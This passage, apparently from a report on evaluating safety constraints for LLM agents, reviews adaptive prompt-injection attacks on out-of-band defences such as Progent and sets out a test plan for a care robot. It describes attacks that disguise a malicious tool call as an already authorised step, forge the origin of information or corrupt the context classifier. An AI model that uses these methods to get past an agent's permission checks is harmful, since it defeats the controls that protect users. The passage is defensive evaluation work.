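where s is the severity of the threat and u is the uncertainty, which rises when measurements are missing or inconsistent. The factor c(u) is 1 up to an uncertainty of 0.5 and then falls steadily to 0 at an uncertainty of 1. When Ahmad and colleagues silenced two of three alarm sources, u rose to 0.6, which makes c(u) 0.8. If s can be at most 1, the limit is then 3.2. Isolating a device counts as 4, so the governor would refuse to isolate even the most dangerous device. This did not arise in the experiment because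 the measured severity stayed low, but it shows how caution under uncertainty can protect an intruder.

Designers can reduce the harm by giving the agent a fallback, such as calling the staff, for when it has no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues also suggest measuring before deployment how often a shield leaves the agent with no permitted action. That measurement covers only normal use, so designers should repeat it with an attacker trying to raise the rate.

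### Attackers who adapt to the defence

CAISI's hijacking tests showed that a system can resist known attacks and still fail against one designed for it, and the same is true of defences.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that enforce policy outside the model, such as Conseca. It cites twelve earlier defences that relied on training the model or filtering its text. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Developers have also tested enforcement outside the model mainly on fixed attacks, though a few adaptive tests exist.

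Enforcement in ordinary code is probably harder to defeat, because persuasion doesn't work on it. But an attacker can still pursue their goal through actions the policy allows, or corrupt the information used to select the policy. Corrupting that information is an attack on the context classifier, so even a system with perfect enforcement needs adaptive tests of how it selects its rules.

Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list and can extend it after reading the results of earlier calls. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step so that the model writing the list would permit it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and handled banking, messaging and office tasks.

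| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The defence held, but the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the text less persuasive to the agent itself. An attacker who knows the system can still use the standard attack, so an adaptive success rate below the standard one understates the worst case. Using the more successful attack for each type of task would give a rate of 4.8%. Excluding office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a defence, raises the three average rates to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

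With Progent, the agent also made about 15 times as many model calls here and completed far fewer tasks. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools based on this kind of enforcement, but they acknowledge that one hand-written attack on one weak model proves little. They recommend that future testers give the attacker full knowledge of the policy and have the attacker optimise text against it, forge the origin of information, persuade the user to approve an action, and look for indirect leaks. They also recommend recording how often the system asks the user for approval.

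### A test plan

A tester should first write a threat model for each class of attack the system is meant to resist, then create pairs of test cases that differ only in the true context. In a pair that tests a false claim, the same visitor tells the care robot the same story both times, but the resident has fallen in only one case. In a pair that tests a staged scene, the heavy object is on the book in one case and beside it in the other.

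The robot needs trusted evidence that differs between the two cases, such as a reading from a sensor in the room. Without it, no design can get both cases right, as with the identical refund emails. A few pairs without such evidence are still worth including because they show which error the robot tends to make. The robot could also pass tests made only of pairs by using shortcuts, so the tester should combine each of several scenes with each of several requests.

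Testers need to report at least two error rates, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish a care robot that intrudes too often from one that lets people die in their rooms. The permissive rate is the share of cases requiring strict constraints in which the agent acted under weaker ones. The restrictive rate is the share of cases requiring weaker constraints in which it acted under stricter ones. Where neither constraint set is stricter overall, as with the care robot, testers can count the errors for each rule separately.

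Testers should measure what the agent did as well as what it decided. Wu and colleagues did this by inspecting the saved result of each action. They report the share of planned cases that ended in a correct execution and the share of executed actions that were wrong. Both measures are necessary because a defence that blocks everything has no wrong executions. Malformed answers stay in the total, so a system cannot improve its score by failing to respond.

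If an agent has a duty to act and a safeguard blocks the action while a theft or a medical emergency continues, the test should also count a violation once the deadline for acting has passed.

The number of test cases limits what a good result can show. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent cases without an error. Ten repetitions of 30 cases are not enough, because repetitions of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. For the adaptive part of the test, the report should give the attacker's success rate for one attempt and for many, and state what the attacker knew.

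Finally, the tester should deliberately set the classifier to the wrong label and run the agent again, to measure how much harm follows when an attack succeeds. If the classifier is separate, the tester can overwrite its output. If a language model judges the context in its own reasoning, the tester can insert a false conclusion there, as Anthropic did with its internal research model. The agent has to carry out its task during this test, because a rule that is supposed to be always on may still fail if the component that enforces it reads the same false text.

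For the care robot, the results might look like this:

| Constraint | Labelled "routine" | Labelled "emergency" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before entering | Holds | Lapses |
| Call the staff at once | Lapses | Holds |
| Never show a visitor medical records | Holds | Holds |

Only the ban on showing records applies regardless of the label the attacker produces. The duty to call the staff does not apply when the classifier mistakes an emergency for a routine situation. The designer should therefore give that duty a second trigger that bypasses the classifier, such as a call button beside the bed or a fall sensor wired directly to the nurses' station.
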